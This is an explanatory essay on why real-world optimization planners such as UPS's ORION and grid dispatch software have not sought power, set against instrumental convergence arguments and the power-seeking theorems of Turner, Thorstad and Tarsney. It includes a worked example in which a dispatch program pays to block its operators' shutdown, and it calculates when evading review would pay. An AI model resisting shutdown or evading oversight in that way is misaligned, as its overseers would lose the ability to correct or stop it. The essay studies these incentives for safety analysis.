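# Why Real-World Optimization Planners Have Not Sought Power

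## What these planners are and why their record matters for AI risk

A planner is software that uses a model of some part of the world to choose a set or sequence of actions that scores well on an objective, such as fuel cost or miles driven. Grid operators use planners to set the output of power plants, parcel carriers to order a van's stops, retailers to restock shelves, and space agencies to schedule a spacecraft's activities. Most of the methods come from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics concerned with running large organizations efficiently, and many are decades older than today's AI. Planners make consequential decisions every day, yet there is no widely known case of one taking resources beyond its remit or resisting shutdown.

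That record bears on a well-known argument about advanced AI called instrumental convergence. According to this argument, many different goal-directed systems will tend to pursue money, computing capacity and continued operation, because these help with a wide range of goals. Planners have pursued objectives for a long time. If they have never sought power, then either planning is less dangerous than the argument suggests, or something else about these particular systems has kept them harmless, and it would be useful to know what.

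### A delivery route, planned every minute

UPS, the American parcel carrier, runs a planner called ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) that gives each of its 55,000 US drivers an order in which to visit the day's customers (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017, *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*). A typical driver has 140 to 160 stops. There are about 10^262 ways to order 150 stops, so no computer could check them all. Instead, ORION repeatedly alters candidate routes, looking for cheaper ones.

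ORION's model of the world consists of the packages in the van, a street map that UPS corrected with GPS traces from its own vehicles, and tables of travel time and distance. The objective is the cost of the route, plus penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. The constraints, the conditions an acceptable plan must meet, include delivery windows and limits on how far a customer's place in the order may drift from the usual pattern. ORION treats both as "soft", so a route can violate them but scores worse if it does. The action menu, the full list of things a planner can decide (its "decision variables" in operations research), contains only the order of the stops. Jack Levis of UPS told the mapping company Esri that people decide which van and driver take each package. The horizon, how far into the future the objective counts consequences, is one driver's working day.

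Whatever the model omits has no influence on the plan. An early version of ORION did not account for how workers had loaded the van, so drivers following its routes had to hunt for packages at the customer's door. It also scheduled deliveries to businesses late in the day, when drivers were due there for pickups. UPS halted that test and rebuilt the model around the drivers' usual routes.

Planners of this kind usually keep revising their plans. During the roughly four hours of loading, ORION checks what each van holds every minute and builds a new route from scratch. The route used to be fixed once the driver left the building. In January 2020 UPS announced an upgrade that recalculates routes through the day as traffic and pickup requests change, and the trade publication Supply Chain Dive later reported that 97% of the vans using ORION had it.

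Electricity dispatch works similarly, with higher stakes. US law, as quoted by the Department of Energy, defines economic dispatch as running generators to serve consumers reliably at the lowest cost, within the operating limits of plants and lines. California's grid operator solves this problem every five minutes. *Real-Time Dispatch Multi-Interval Optimization* (Kalaskar and Bautista Alderete, 2021) describes a program that picks an output level for every generator and battery over up to thirteen five-minute intervals. Only the first interval is binding. The rest are advisory, and the next run replaces them.

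In one example, a run starting at 6:55 left a battery idle while electricity sold for $236 per megawatt-hour, because the forecast for the next interval was near $600 and the battery held too little charge to sell throughout the hour. By 7:00, congestion on a transmission line had eased. The price was $178, and the new run sold 176 megawatts instead of the 212 in the old plan. An earlier plan affects a later one only through what it has already changed in the world, such as the battery's charge.

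### Three properties of a dangerous system

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the version of the argument that is easiest to check against software like this, because he spells out which systems he has in mind. He was writing at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later. The systems in question have three properties:

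- Agentic planning: the system uses models of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and it carries those plans out.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment would bring about. As a rough test, the system could answer questions about what would follow if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and it would use the answers in its planning.
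- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion.

Carlsmith's clear cases of agentic planning include the Go-playing program AlphaGo and MuZero, which learns its own model of a board game or video game and plans with it. He also counts some self-driving cars, as far as he understands how they work. Thermostats don't count, because nothing in them resembles planning with a model. AlphaGo has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board, and Carlsmith doubts that self-driving cars have it either.

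Dispatch programs and route optimizers are not on his list. The table applies his definitions to them clause by clause.

| Clause | Grid dispatch program | Route optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Makes plans | Yes, output levels for about an hour | Yes, an order of stops |
| Executes them | Yes, for the binding interval, through the plants that follow it | Only through the driver |
| In pursuit of objectives | Yes, lowest cost | Yes, cheapest route |
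| On the basis of a model of the world | Yes: demand, plant limits, lines | Yes: packages, map, travel times |
| Model represents what power would bring about | No | No |
| Outperforms the best humans | Very likely, at this speed and scale | Beats drivers on average |
| At tasks that confer significant power | Arguable | No |

Whether ORION executes its plans depends on how broadly one defines execution. Carlsmith defines it broadly enough that a system that only answers questions can count as an agent. He excludes software that generates plans without using them to promote an objective of its own, such as a language model that writes a business plan on request. ORION meets his definition because it chooses which route to output by how well the route scores. However, it scores each route on the assumption that someone will drive it. It does not predict how a driver will respond to seeing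 the route, so it cannot favor a route for its effect on the driver. A planner that scored the effects of its own output on people would be more worrying, even with the same objective and map.

Both programs plainly lack strategic awareness. The California model represents generators, batteries, demand and transmission limits, but not the computers that run it, the staff who can override it or the agency that could replace it. A dispatch program can calculate what an extra megawatt of transmission capacity would be worth, but it doesn't represent how to obtain the line, even though control over a line is arguably a form of power over the environment.

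Dispatch has a good claim to advanced capability, because a whole state depends on the result and nobody could redo the calculation by hand every five minutes. But Carlsmith uses this clause to pick out skills that would make a system's power-seeking a serious concern, and skill at balancing supply and demand would not help a program escape its operators.

So, like AlphaGo, these planners plan but lack strategic awareness. Carlsmith's statement of instrumental convergence covers only systems that have all three properties and pursue flawed objectives through strategically aware planning. Dispatch software has run for decades without seeking power, which does not contradict his claim but does count against any looser version in which planning toward an objective is enough to produce power-seeking. Whether planning is the right warning sign at all remains in dispute.

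### Harm, authorized acquisition and power-seeking

Carlsmith's example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid fits dispatch almost exactly. The system's designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives causes it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. Carlsmith calls this behavior misaligned, meaning that it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. It might do serious damage in town B, but it is not power-seeking, because the system doesn't try to gain or keep power. It would become power-seeking if the system broke into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it.

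Causing harm is therefore different from seeking power, and a list of accidents that planners have caused would not show whether any of them sought power. The difference matters to Carlsmith because a system that does damage without seeking power can do only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not resist attempts to fix it.

A planner can also acquire resources without seeking power. Power-seeking means active efforts by a system to gain or keep resources, influence or its own operation in ways its designers did not intend. In another of the California cases, a battery's owner had committed it to deliver power from 7:00. At 6:15 it held 1.77 megawatt-hours and needed 10.85. The dispatch program started charging it at once, at a price of about $25 per megawatt-hour, although the owner had bid only about $3. On its own, that purchase loses money. The program made it because stored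 energy would be useful later, which is the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence describes. But charging was one of the program's allowed actions, the battery's capacity set the limit, and the designers built the program to look ahead in this way. This is authorized acquisition, which means obtaining resources that the designers allowed the system to obtain, within limits they set.

The line between the two is blurry because it depends on designers' intentions. Carlsmith points out that AlphaGo's designers intended its strong play without foreseeing the individual moves, and that designers may have no intentions at all about circumstances they never thought of. The definition could also exclude real exceptions, since a planner with generous limits could hoard a great deal and still count as authorized. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses a broader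 definition, attempts to acquire "excessive or prohibited" resources, which would cover some of that hoarding. Excessive but permitted cases are worth mentioning wherever they turn up, even though they don't count as power-seeking in the narrower sense.

### Four explanations

Four features of these planners' design could each explain why they have stayed within their remit. Each explanation yields a prediction about what would happen if engineers removed only that feature.

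- Bounded objectives. An objective that stops counting after an hour, or after today's deliveries, leaves little time for extra power to pay off. Give the same planner a long or open-ended objective, and it should start to accumulate resources and protect its own operation.
- Fixed action menus. A planner chooses only among the variables its designers listed, and copying itself to another server is not one of them. Add open-ended actions, such as running code or sending messages, and it should use them to gain power wherever that improves the score.
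- People in the loop. Someone approves, changes or carries out each plan, and would refuse to go along with a grab. Planners that act without such a person should then show power-seeking. Where people do review plans, their records should contain attempts that they threw out.
- Model scope. The model represents nothing about power over people or about shutdown, so no plan can score better by affecting them. Put them into the model, and the planner should begin to prefer plans that keep it running.

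These overlap with conditions that Carlsmith later listed in a 2025 essay, the second in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* According to the essay, for an AI to seek power in the way people worry about, its search has to include power-seeking plans, which requires a good enough model of the world. Its goals have to concern outcomes over a period long enough to obtain the power and then use it. (An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would be useful.) Power-seeking also has to look better, all things considered, than the best alternative, given the chance of success and how bad failure would be.

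Power-seeking requires all of these conditions together, so the absence of any one is enough to prevent it. This complicates the four predictions. If engineers extended a dispatch program's horizon from an hour to ten years and saw no power-seeking, the short horizon might still have been a working safeguard, because the limited set of available actions could have prevented the same behavior by itself. Similarly, a planner can deliberately avoid shutdown only if its model represents shutdown and an available action affects it, so adding just one of these changes nothing. Removing one safeguard tests whether it was the only obstacle, but comparing the safeguards also requires removing them in combination.

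Unlike the other three explanations, the explanation that human review has held back power-seeking planners implies that there should be a record of rejected plans. In Carlsmith's framework, the prospect of getting caught can deter a system that foresees it. But a planner whose model contains no reviewers cannot foresee a refusal, so people can only block its plans after it proposes them.

### What a clean record can mean

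The claim that these planners have never sought power rests mostly on the absence of published cases. The people in a position to notice one are drivers and local dispatch supervisors at a parcel carrier, control-room staff and market analysts at a grid operator, and the engineers who maintain the code. They would see an odd result, such as a battery charging at the wrong moment or an order far too large, and would probably record it as a bug.

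On July 8, 2021, a California operator instructed a large battery to charge, but the dispatch software discharged it instead, selling power at about $45 per megawatt-hour when the owner had asked for $250. Kalaskar and Bautista Alderete trace this apparent defiance to a mistaken instruction and a software fault. The operator's instruction was for 184 megawatts, although 79 would have filled the battery in an hour. When analysts reran the case without the fault, the discharge disappeared. The software neither gained nor protected anything by discharging the battery, so the case is not an exception to the record of planners not seeking power. A real exception might go unnoticed, though, because few people who study AI risk would think to look in places like the market surveillance committee slides where this case appeared.

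Public databases of AI incidents are poorly suited to studying these planners, though they would be the more obvious place to look. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the main databases draw on news articles and that outsiders cannot see companies' own incident files. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them from English-language media. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The press is also unlikely to cover a technical oddity that kills nobody. Legal reporting duties do little to fill the gap. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the laws in California and New York apply only to a handful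 of frontier AI developers. They therefore do not cover a parcel carrier's route software.

Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm as a basic error in reading incident counts. For a planner's misbehavior to become public, someone has to notice it, trace it to the software, write it down and tell outsiders, and then a journalist or a database has to pick it up. If, for illustration, an event had a 50% chance of getting through each of these five steps, about 3% of events would become public. The lack of a report would then be almost no evidence that a single event had not happened. After a hundred independent events, however, the chance of no reports at all would be about 4%. On these assumptions, the clean record is decent evidence that planners do not routinely seek power, but very weak evidence that none ever has.

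An active search can quickly turn up many more incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected more than 183,000 transcripts that users of AI systems had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behavior, such as ignoring direct instructions or getting around safeguards. News-based databases were poorly placed to pick up most of these. The systems involved were chatbots and AI agents, not planners like ORION, and the count covers much more than power-seeking. Route optimizers have no comparable stream of public transcripts to search.

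A negative test is stronger evidence than any of this. In a negative test, an experimenter gives a system the opportunity to seek power and something to gain from it, watches with a method that would catch any attempt, and sees none. Ordinary operation rarely meets those conditions, however long it goes on. A program that runs every five minutes makes over 105,000 runs a year, but if none of its available actions would let it take power, those runs don't test whether it would do so given the chance.

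## What the mathematics says about resources and shutdown

A small dispatch problem shows what would have to change before a planner acquired resources or avoided a shutdown. A city needs 100 megawatts (MW) for the next hour. Plant A, which is far away, generates power at $20 per megawatt-hour and could supply the whole city, but the line from it carries only 60 MW. Plant B, inside the city, can produce 100 MW at $50 per megawatt-hour. The program chooses two values, the output of A and the output of B, and minimizes the total cost of the hour.

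A is cheaper, so the program takes 60 MW from A, which fills the line, and the other 40 MW from B, the local plant. The total cost is 60 × $20 + 40 × $50 = $3,200. Real dispatch software solves the same kind of problem for many more plants and lines.

### The price of a constraint

If the line could carry one more megawatt, A would replace one megawatt of B, and the hour would cost $30 less. That $30 is the line's shadow price, which is how much the best achievable objective would improve if someone loosened the constraint by one unit. Potomac Economics' *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?* similarly defines the shadow price of a real line as the change in total production cost from relieving the constraint by one megawatt.

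A shadow price holds only for small changes. Each megawatt of line capacity between 60 and 100 MW saves $30, but anything beyond 100 MW saves nothing because the city has no use for it. *Summer Tutorial* (Hedman, 2025), a course on electricity prices, works through a similar network with plants at $50 and $60 and a 100 MW line. When demand exactly equals the line's capacity, the price in the city can be anywhere from $50 to $60, because one megawatt less demand would save $50 and one megawatt more would cost $60.

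The program has no variable for increasing the line's capacity, so even if the shadow price were $30,000, the program would only set the output of two plants. The people who decide whether to build a bigger line can use the shadow price.

### Renting more line

Suppose the program can also rent line capacity for the hour at $10 per megawatt. Each rented megawatt saves $30 before rent, so the program rents all 40 MW it can use and turns B off, which lowers the total cost to $2,400. If the designers cap the rental at 15 MW, the program rents exactly 15 MW and the total cost is $2,900. The cap then has its own shadow price of $20 per megawatt.

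This acquisition is authorized, and the objective is unchanged. Two programs can minimize the same objective function even if one acquires nothing and the other acquires everything its limit allows.

The program stops at 40 MW only because the city needs no more power. If it could also sell surplus to a neighboring region at $35, it would make a $5 profit on each extra megawatt from A, which costs $20 to generate and $10 to move. The program would then rent capacity until the line's owner had none left or A reached full output. A designer might add such a sale for commercial reasons without noticing that the city's demand would no longer limit how much capacity is worth renting.

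A general result about enlarging the set of allowed plans underlies all this. Let S be the set of plans a planner may choose from, and let T be a larger set that contains all of S.

1. The best plan in S is also in T.
2. So the best plan in T scores at least as well as the best plan in S.

The proof makes no assumption about the objective, so it holds for every objective. Nobody can reasonably dispute this part of instrumental convergence. But it guarantees only that a planner with a larger set of options can do at least as well, which may mean no better, as with the 101st megawatt of line. It also assumes that the planner finds the best plan. A route optimizer like ORION, which improves candidate routes by trial, could do worse with a larger set of routes because it has more bad ones to search through.

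The extra options must also leave the old ones intact. Hedman says that raising the capacity of an existing line guarantees a solution at least as good, and he distinguishes this from adding a new line. A new line changes how current divides among all the others, so it can rule out plans that used to work. A better overall solution can still leave some people worse off. In one of Hedman's three-node examples, raising the limits on two lines cuts the total cost from $11,500 to $10,300, but the price at one node rises from $50 to $85 and no price falls.

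The biggest limitation here is that the result only compares two sets of plans and doesn't give the planner a way to get from the smaller set to the larger one. The rental option provides a way, unlike the shadow price alone.

### When blocking a shutdown saves money

The earlier example with the 60 MW line and no renting can be extended to two hours, with a 10% chance that the operators stop the program before the second hour and run B alone, at 100 × $50 = $5,000. The expected cost is $3,200 for the first hour and 0.9 × $3,200 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $3,380 for the second, or $6,580 in total. If the program can also block the stop for $50, doing so lowers the expected cost to $3,200 + $3,200 + $50 = $6,450, so the program blocks the stop to save $130.

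Although nobody gave this program a goal of staying on, a stop raises the cost it minimizes, because the operators' fallback is $1,800 an hour more expensive. If the fallback cost only $3,000, the program would not act to prevent the stop, and it would even spend up to $180 on an action that made the stop certain.

Blocking lowers the expected cost whenever

chance of a stop × extra cost per hour × hours affected > price of blocking.

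Here the left side is 0.1 × $1,800 × 1 = $180. If blocking a stop cost $200, the two-hour program would not do so, but a three-hour program would, assuming that a stop lasts until the end of the horizon. A short horizon is therefore a safeguard that weakens gradually as the horizon lengthens. More resources also make blocking worth more. With 40 MW of rented line, an hour under the program costs $2,400, the fallback costs $2,600 more, and blocking is worth up to $260.

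The incentive vanishes if any one of three ingredients is missing.

| Version of the program | Cost it calculates without blocking | Cost it calculates with blocking | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour horizon, stop in the model, blocking on the menu | $6,580 | $6,450 | Blocks the stop |
| Same, but a one-hour horizon | $3,200 | $3,250 | Leaves it alone |
| Same, but no stop in the model | $6,400 | $6,450 | Leaves it alone |
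| Same, but no blocking action | $6,580 | No such plan | Leaves it alone |

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. It represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable, meaning a reason to influence that variable as a means to its objective, only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the objective. In the example, the path runs from the blocking action to whether the program stops, then to the cost of the second hour. Removing the blocking action removes the first arrow, a one-hour horizon removes the second, and a model without the stop lacks the middle variable.

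They distinguish this from "value of control", which a variable has if the agent would benefit from setting it, whether or not the agent can. The line in the original problem has value of control, which the $30 shadow price measures. There is no control incentive, because no arrow leads from the program's decisions to the line's capacity, but the rental option adds that arrow.

A complete path shows only that an incentive is possible. When blocking costs $200, the path is complete, but the two-hour program still doesn't block the stop. The diagram for a dispatch program is the model its engineers wrote down, but that model may not be enough for a system that learns from real outcomes. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that maximizes clicks and can get more of them by changing users' opinions, perhaps by provoking strong emotions that make people easier to predict. It could learn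 to do this from the clicks alone, even if no engineer wrote "opinions" into a model. Their remedy is to reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing opinions no longer affects the reward.

If an operator strikes out the $50 action, the incentive remains, and the program will propose the action again in the next run. Including the review in the model can remove the incentive. If operators always stop the program when they notice an attempt to block them, blocking lowers the expected cost only when the chance that they notice is below about 7%.

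The program's planning horizon, model and menu of actions can each be limited or not, which makes eight versions. Only the version with none of these limits can block shutdown. We therefore cannot tell which limit matters by studying systems that have all three, and experiments with off switches have to remove all three limits together.

### A theorem about most objectives

The program in the example blocks the stop because of its particular objective and prices. The broader worry about advanced AI is that most objectives would favor staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim.

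The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The world has a finite number of states. In each state, the agent collects a reward that depends on that state and picks an action, which determines the probability of moving to each possible next state. A discount rate, γ, sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0 only the next state matters, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

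Power, in this setting, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The formal definition averages over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent starting in state s could collect under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

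"Most objectives" also needs a definition, since there are infinitely many. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward. A statement holds for most objectives if, for every starting function, at least as many shuffles support it as oppose it. For example, if an agent can end up either shut down or in one of two other permanent states, and the three rewards are all different, there are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, and one of the other states gets it in four.

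The theorem generalizes this count. If an agent's possible futures in one state include a relabeled copy of its possible futures in another, the first state, with more options, gives it at least as much power for most objectives. Under similar conditions, actions that keep options open are optimal at least as often as actions that close them. These results hold at every discount rate, but they require parts of the environment to match exactly, which is a hard condition to meet. The conditions are easier to meet for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends to end up where more permanent outcomes are available.

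Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Because shutdown is a single permanent outcome and staying on usually leads to many, the policies with the highest long-run average reward avoid shutdown for most reward functions, in this sense of "most". The case for resources is weaker, because the paper only conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. It also gives an example in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions, and notes that its proofs cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds.

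The shutdown result does not apply to ordinary planners, because their models have no state in which the program is off. Applied to the states that a dispatch model does contain, the theorem would describe things like the benefit of keeping a battery charged. The shutdown result also concerns an unlimited future, while California's dispatch program looks about an hour ahead. In Turner and colleagues' own example, when only immediate reward counts (γ = 0) and rewards follow the same random distribution in every state, the action that leads to more options is no more likely to be optimal than the action that leads to fewer.

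Shuffling a dispatch objective might produce one that rewards blackouts or burning fuel for nothing, which no grid operator would install. When the objective is known, one can calculate what it favors, as with the $3,000 fallback that made shutdown the program's best option. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but they reply that it may still be hard to write a reward function that doesn't favor harmful power-seeking. That argument is stronger for an agent with an open-ended job than for a program that only sets the output of power plants.

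Optimality is the only condition that does not exclude dispatch software, which behaves almost optimally within its own model. The common objection that real AI systems are never optimal therefore does not help explain why this software has not sought power.

### Being useful and being pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind combine claims that need separate support. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) defines Goal Realization as the claim that certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe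 needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

The enlargement result supports only Goal Realization. It shows that more resources would help an agent meet its goal, not that the agent would pursue them. In the first version of the dispatch program, for example, more line would help, but the program does nothing to get it. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because his other values hold him back, whereas the program has only one objective. It will block a stop once that action is available, is represented in the model, and doesn't set back the objective too much. Planners' record of not seeking power is therefore weak support for the idea that competing concerns would hold back agents in general.

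In response to Turner and colleagues' theorem, Thorstad argues that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people, and that only the conjecture about resources connects the two. He also imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most reward functions would favor going there. If agents really would go, adding Dreamland is an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behavior.

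The strongest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. Most rearrangements of those values would favor avoiding shutdown, but this matters only if training could easily have produced those rearrangements. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he finds it implausible that a different upbringing could easily have swapped the two numbers.

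The strongest answer to Thorstad so far comes from another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, whose *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney's results are about what agents choose, so they come closer to Goal Pursuit. His agent chooses between branches, each offering a set of "lotteries", or probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about. It picks the branch with the best expected result by its own goals, and picks at random if there is a tie. Its goals are also drawn at random, in a way that favors no outcome in advance and rules out no set of goals, though the agent always prefers some outcomes to others.

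If one branch offers every lottery that the other does and more, the agent is more likely to take the larger branch, because the smaller one can never be strictly better and for some goals the larger one is. If the larger branch's set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller's in every direction, the agent takes the larger branch with probability 1, and would accept some small risk or loss to do so. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has one lottery left and a surviving agent could get about the same one by doing nothing. This argument compares sets of lotteries instead of counting states, so it does not imply that agents would walk into Dreamland.

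However, real options are rarely nested, because most choices close off something. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could predict the choices of random agents in every case. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, each with the same four possible outcomes. The first branch lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dislikes one does better on the first branch, where a good result is certain, than on the second, where the chance is 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome does better on the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which branch gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on its goals.

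Tarsney concludes that his results are most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. They may predict little about agents in a world where nobody can get close to it. He also offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems would be close to random. So he narrows the gap between showing that power is useful and showing that agents will pursue it, for agents that maximize expected results, but he does not answer Thorstad's objection about where values come from.

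### How an agent generates its plans

Turner's later work focuses more on how the agent chooses. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It treats a decision procedure as a function that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. The procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that leads to the first set can be rearranged into one that leads to the second. If each of those settings has n distinct rearrangements of this kind, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

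The simplest illustration uses the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest reward survives under most settings. So does a crude procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and goes left only on a 1. A "stubborn" procedure goes left whatever its setting, so it is not retargetable and shows no tendency to survive.

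The stubborn procedure faces the same maze, ghost and fruit as the others, so the tendency to survive must depend on how the agent turns goals into plans, not just on the world or the set of possible plans. A prediction about an AI system therefore needs an assumption about which plans the system would find and select, even if most plans that would achieve a very ambitious goal would also involve seizing control. A common argument about AI risk omits this assumption and treats the danger as lying in the plans themselves.

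The two-hour dispatch problem separates these contributions. The world determines the costs, which are $6,450 for the cheapest plan overall and $6,580 for the cheapest plan that leaves the operators alone. A program that only minimizes cost blocks the stop, while one that minimizes cost under a rule against blocking chooses the plan that costs $130 more. A program that accepts the first plan it finds below $6,600 could do either.

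If the last program's target were changed to $6,500, though, only plans that block the stop could reach it. This example illustrates the most promising reply to Turner's later argument. If the goals people set for advanced AI are hard enough, perhaps nearly all successful plans involve taking control, and then differences in how agents choose would rarely matter in practice. Whether hard goals are like this is an open empirical question. Even if they are, a program with a firm rule against blocking the stop would miss the $6,500 target and leave its operators in charge.

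Turner and Tadepalli give another reason not to take much comfort from the stubborn procedure. People want agents they can direct to many different tasks, and that flexibility is a form of retargetability. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful.

Ordinary planners are very retargetable among the plans on their menus. If A and B swap prices, the same program takes all 100 MW from B. This flexibility does no harm because none of those plans blocks a stop or acquires anything the designers left off the menu. But choosing the lowest-cost plan contributes nothing to these programs' good record. With a wider menu and a fuller model, the same procedure blocked the operators to save $130.

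## Inside grid dispatch and delivery routing

Power plants differ in how fast they can respond, so grid operators plan in stages. Because a large steam plant may need many hours to heat up, operators must decide the day before whether to run it, a decision called unit commitment. They can wait until a few minutes beforehand to decide how much it should produce. This second decision is called economic dispatch, and it covers only plants that are already on, as Hong Chen explains in *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch (SCED) Overview*.

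Chen wrote this at PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 US states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. PJM publishes its procedures in detail, so readers can follow a plan from one stage to the next.

### Choosing which plants run

Plant owners send PJM offers that include a price per megawatt-hour, a startup cost and a minimum run time. A commitment program then searches for the cheapest combination of plants for each hour of the next day. If PJM cannot complete this by 11:59 p.m., it treats the day-ahead market as suspended and sets its prices to zero, according to its manual for the energy and reserve markets (PJM, 2025).

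Because restarting a plant costs money, this program sometimes keeps one running when other plants could supply the power for less. Suppose demand drops for six hours overnight, and a plant that must produce at least 100 MW while it is on costs $10 per megawatt-hour more than the alternatives. Keeping it on at that minimum costs an extra $6,000. If restarting it in the morning would cost $10,000, the program keeps it on.

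This is the same calculation as in the example where a dispatch program paid $50 to block its own shutdown, but with a power plant in place of the program. Commitment software routinely avoids costly plant shutdowns because its model includes whether each plant is on, and the software can decide this. The model doesn't include whether the software itself is on, and the software can't decide that.

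PJM revises its day-ahead choice of power plants several times. A reliability analysis adds plants if forecast demand exceeds the amount bought in the market. PJM makes further commitment runs at 9:00, 14:15 and 18:00, shortly before the deadlines for booking space on gas pipelines, so that gas plants have time to arrange fuel. Another program, which looks two hours ahead, only recommends which additional plants to start, but it makes the decision itself for customers who have offered to cut their consumption for a price.

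### Choosing how much they produce

The dispatch program runs every five minutes and plans for conditions about ten minutes ahead. It minimizes production cost by setting the output of each running plant, the spare capacity each plant must hold, and cuts in consumption by customers who have offered them. The main constraints are that supply must equal demand, no line may carry more than its limit, and no plant may exceed its maximum output or change output faster than it physically can.

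The simplest version of grid dispatch used in practice is a linear program, meaning its costs and limits are all weighted sums of the decisions. It has tens of thousands of variables and constraints, and standard software solves it in a few seconds, according to *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch for Real-Time Energy Market Clearing* (Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023).

Chen gives an example with three plants. The cheapest, at $25 per megawatt-hour, is already at its maximum of 400 MW. A $30 plant is producing 20 MW and can change by 4 MW a minute. A $35 plant is producing its minimum of 10 MW and can change by 2 MW a minute. Demand is about to rise from 430 to 480 MW in ten minutes. The $30 plant can add only 40 MW in that time, so the $35 plant has to supply the last 10 MW, and the price rises to $35. If demand then stays at 480 MW, the next run shifts those 10 MW to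 the $30 plant and the price falls back to $30.

Each PJM run considers a single target time, whereas California's and New York's programs plan over about an hour. PJM's calculation uses the past only as a starting point. For example, if a plant is producing 60 MW, can change its output by 2 MW a minute, and has a last approved target of 70 MW, the program assumes that it will reach 70 MW in five minutes. The new target can therefore be at most 80 MW.

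Line limits are less rigid than in the small examples so far. PJM caps what the program may spend to relieve an overloaded line, by default at $2,000 per megawatt of relief per hour. Suppose a plant charges $50 per megawatt-hour more than the going price, and only 2% of any change in its output shows up on the overloaded line. Relieving the line by one megawatt then takes a 50 MW change and costs $2,500 an hour. Because this is above the cap, the program lets the flow exceed the program's limit for that line.

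A dispatcher who still wants the relief can raise the maximum, typically to 25% above the cost of the plant that could help, or $3,125 here, but the program cannot. The objective is bounded in amount as well as time, and people adjust the maximum while the system is running.

### Spare capacity

A plant can fail without warning, so every operator holds reserves, which are idle capacity that could produce power within a set time. In Chen's formulation, a plant's output plus its reserve cannot exceed its maximum output, and its reserve cannot exceed what the plant could add in that time.

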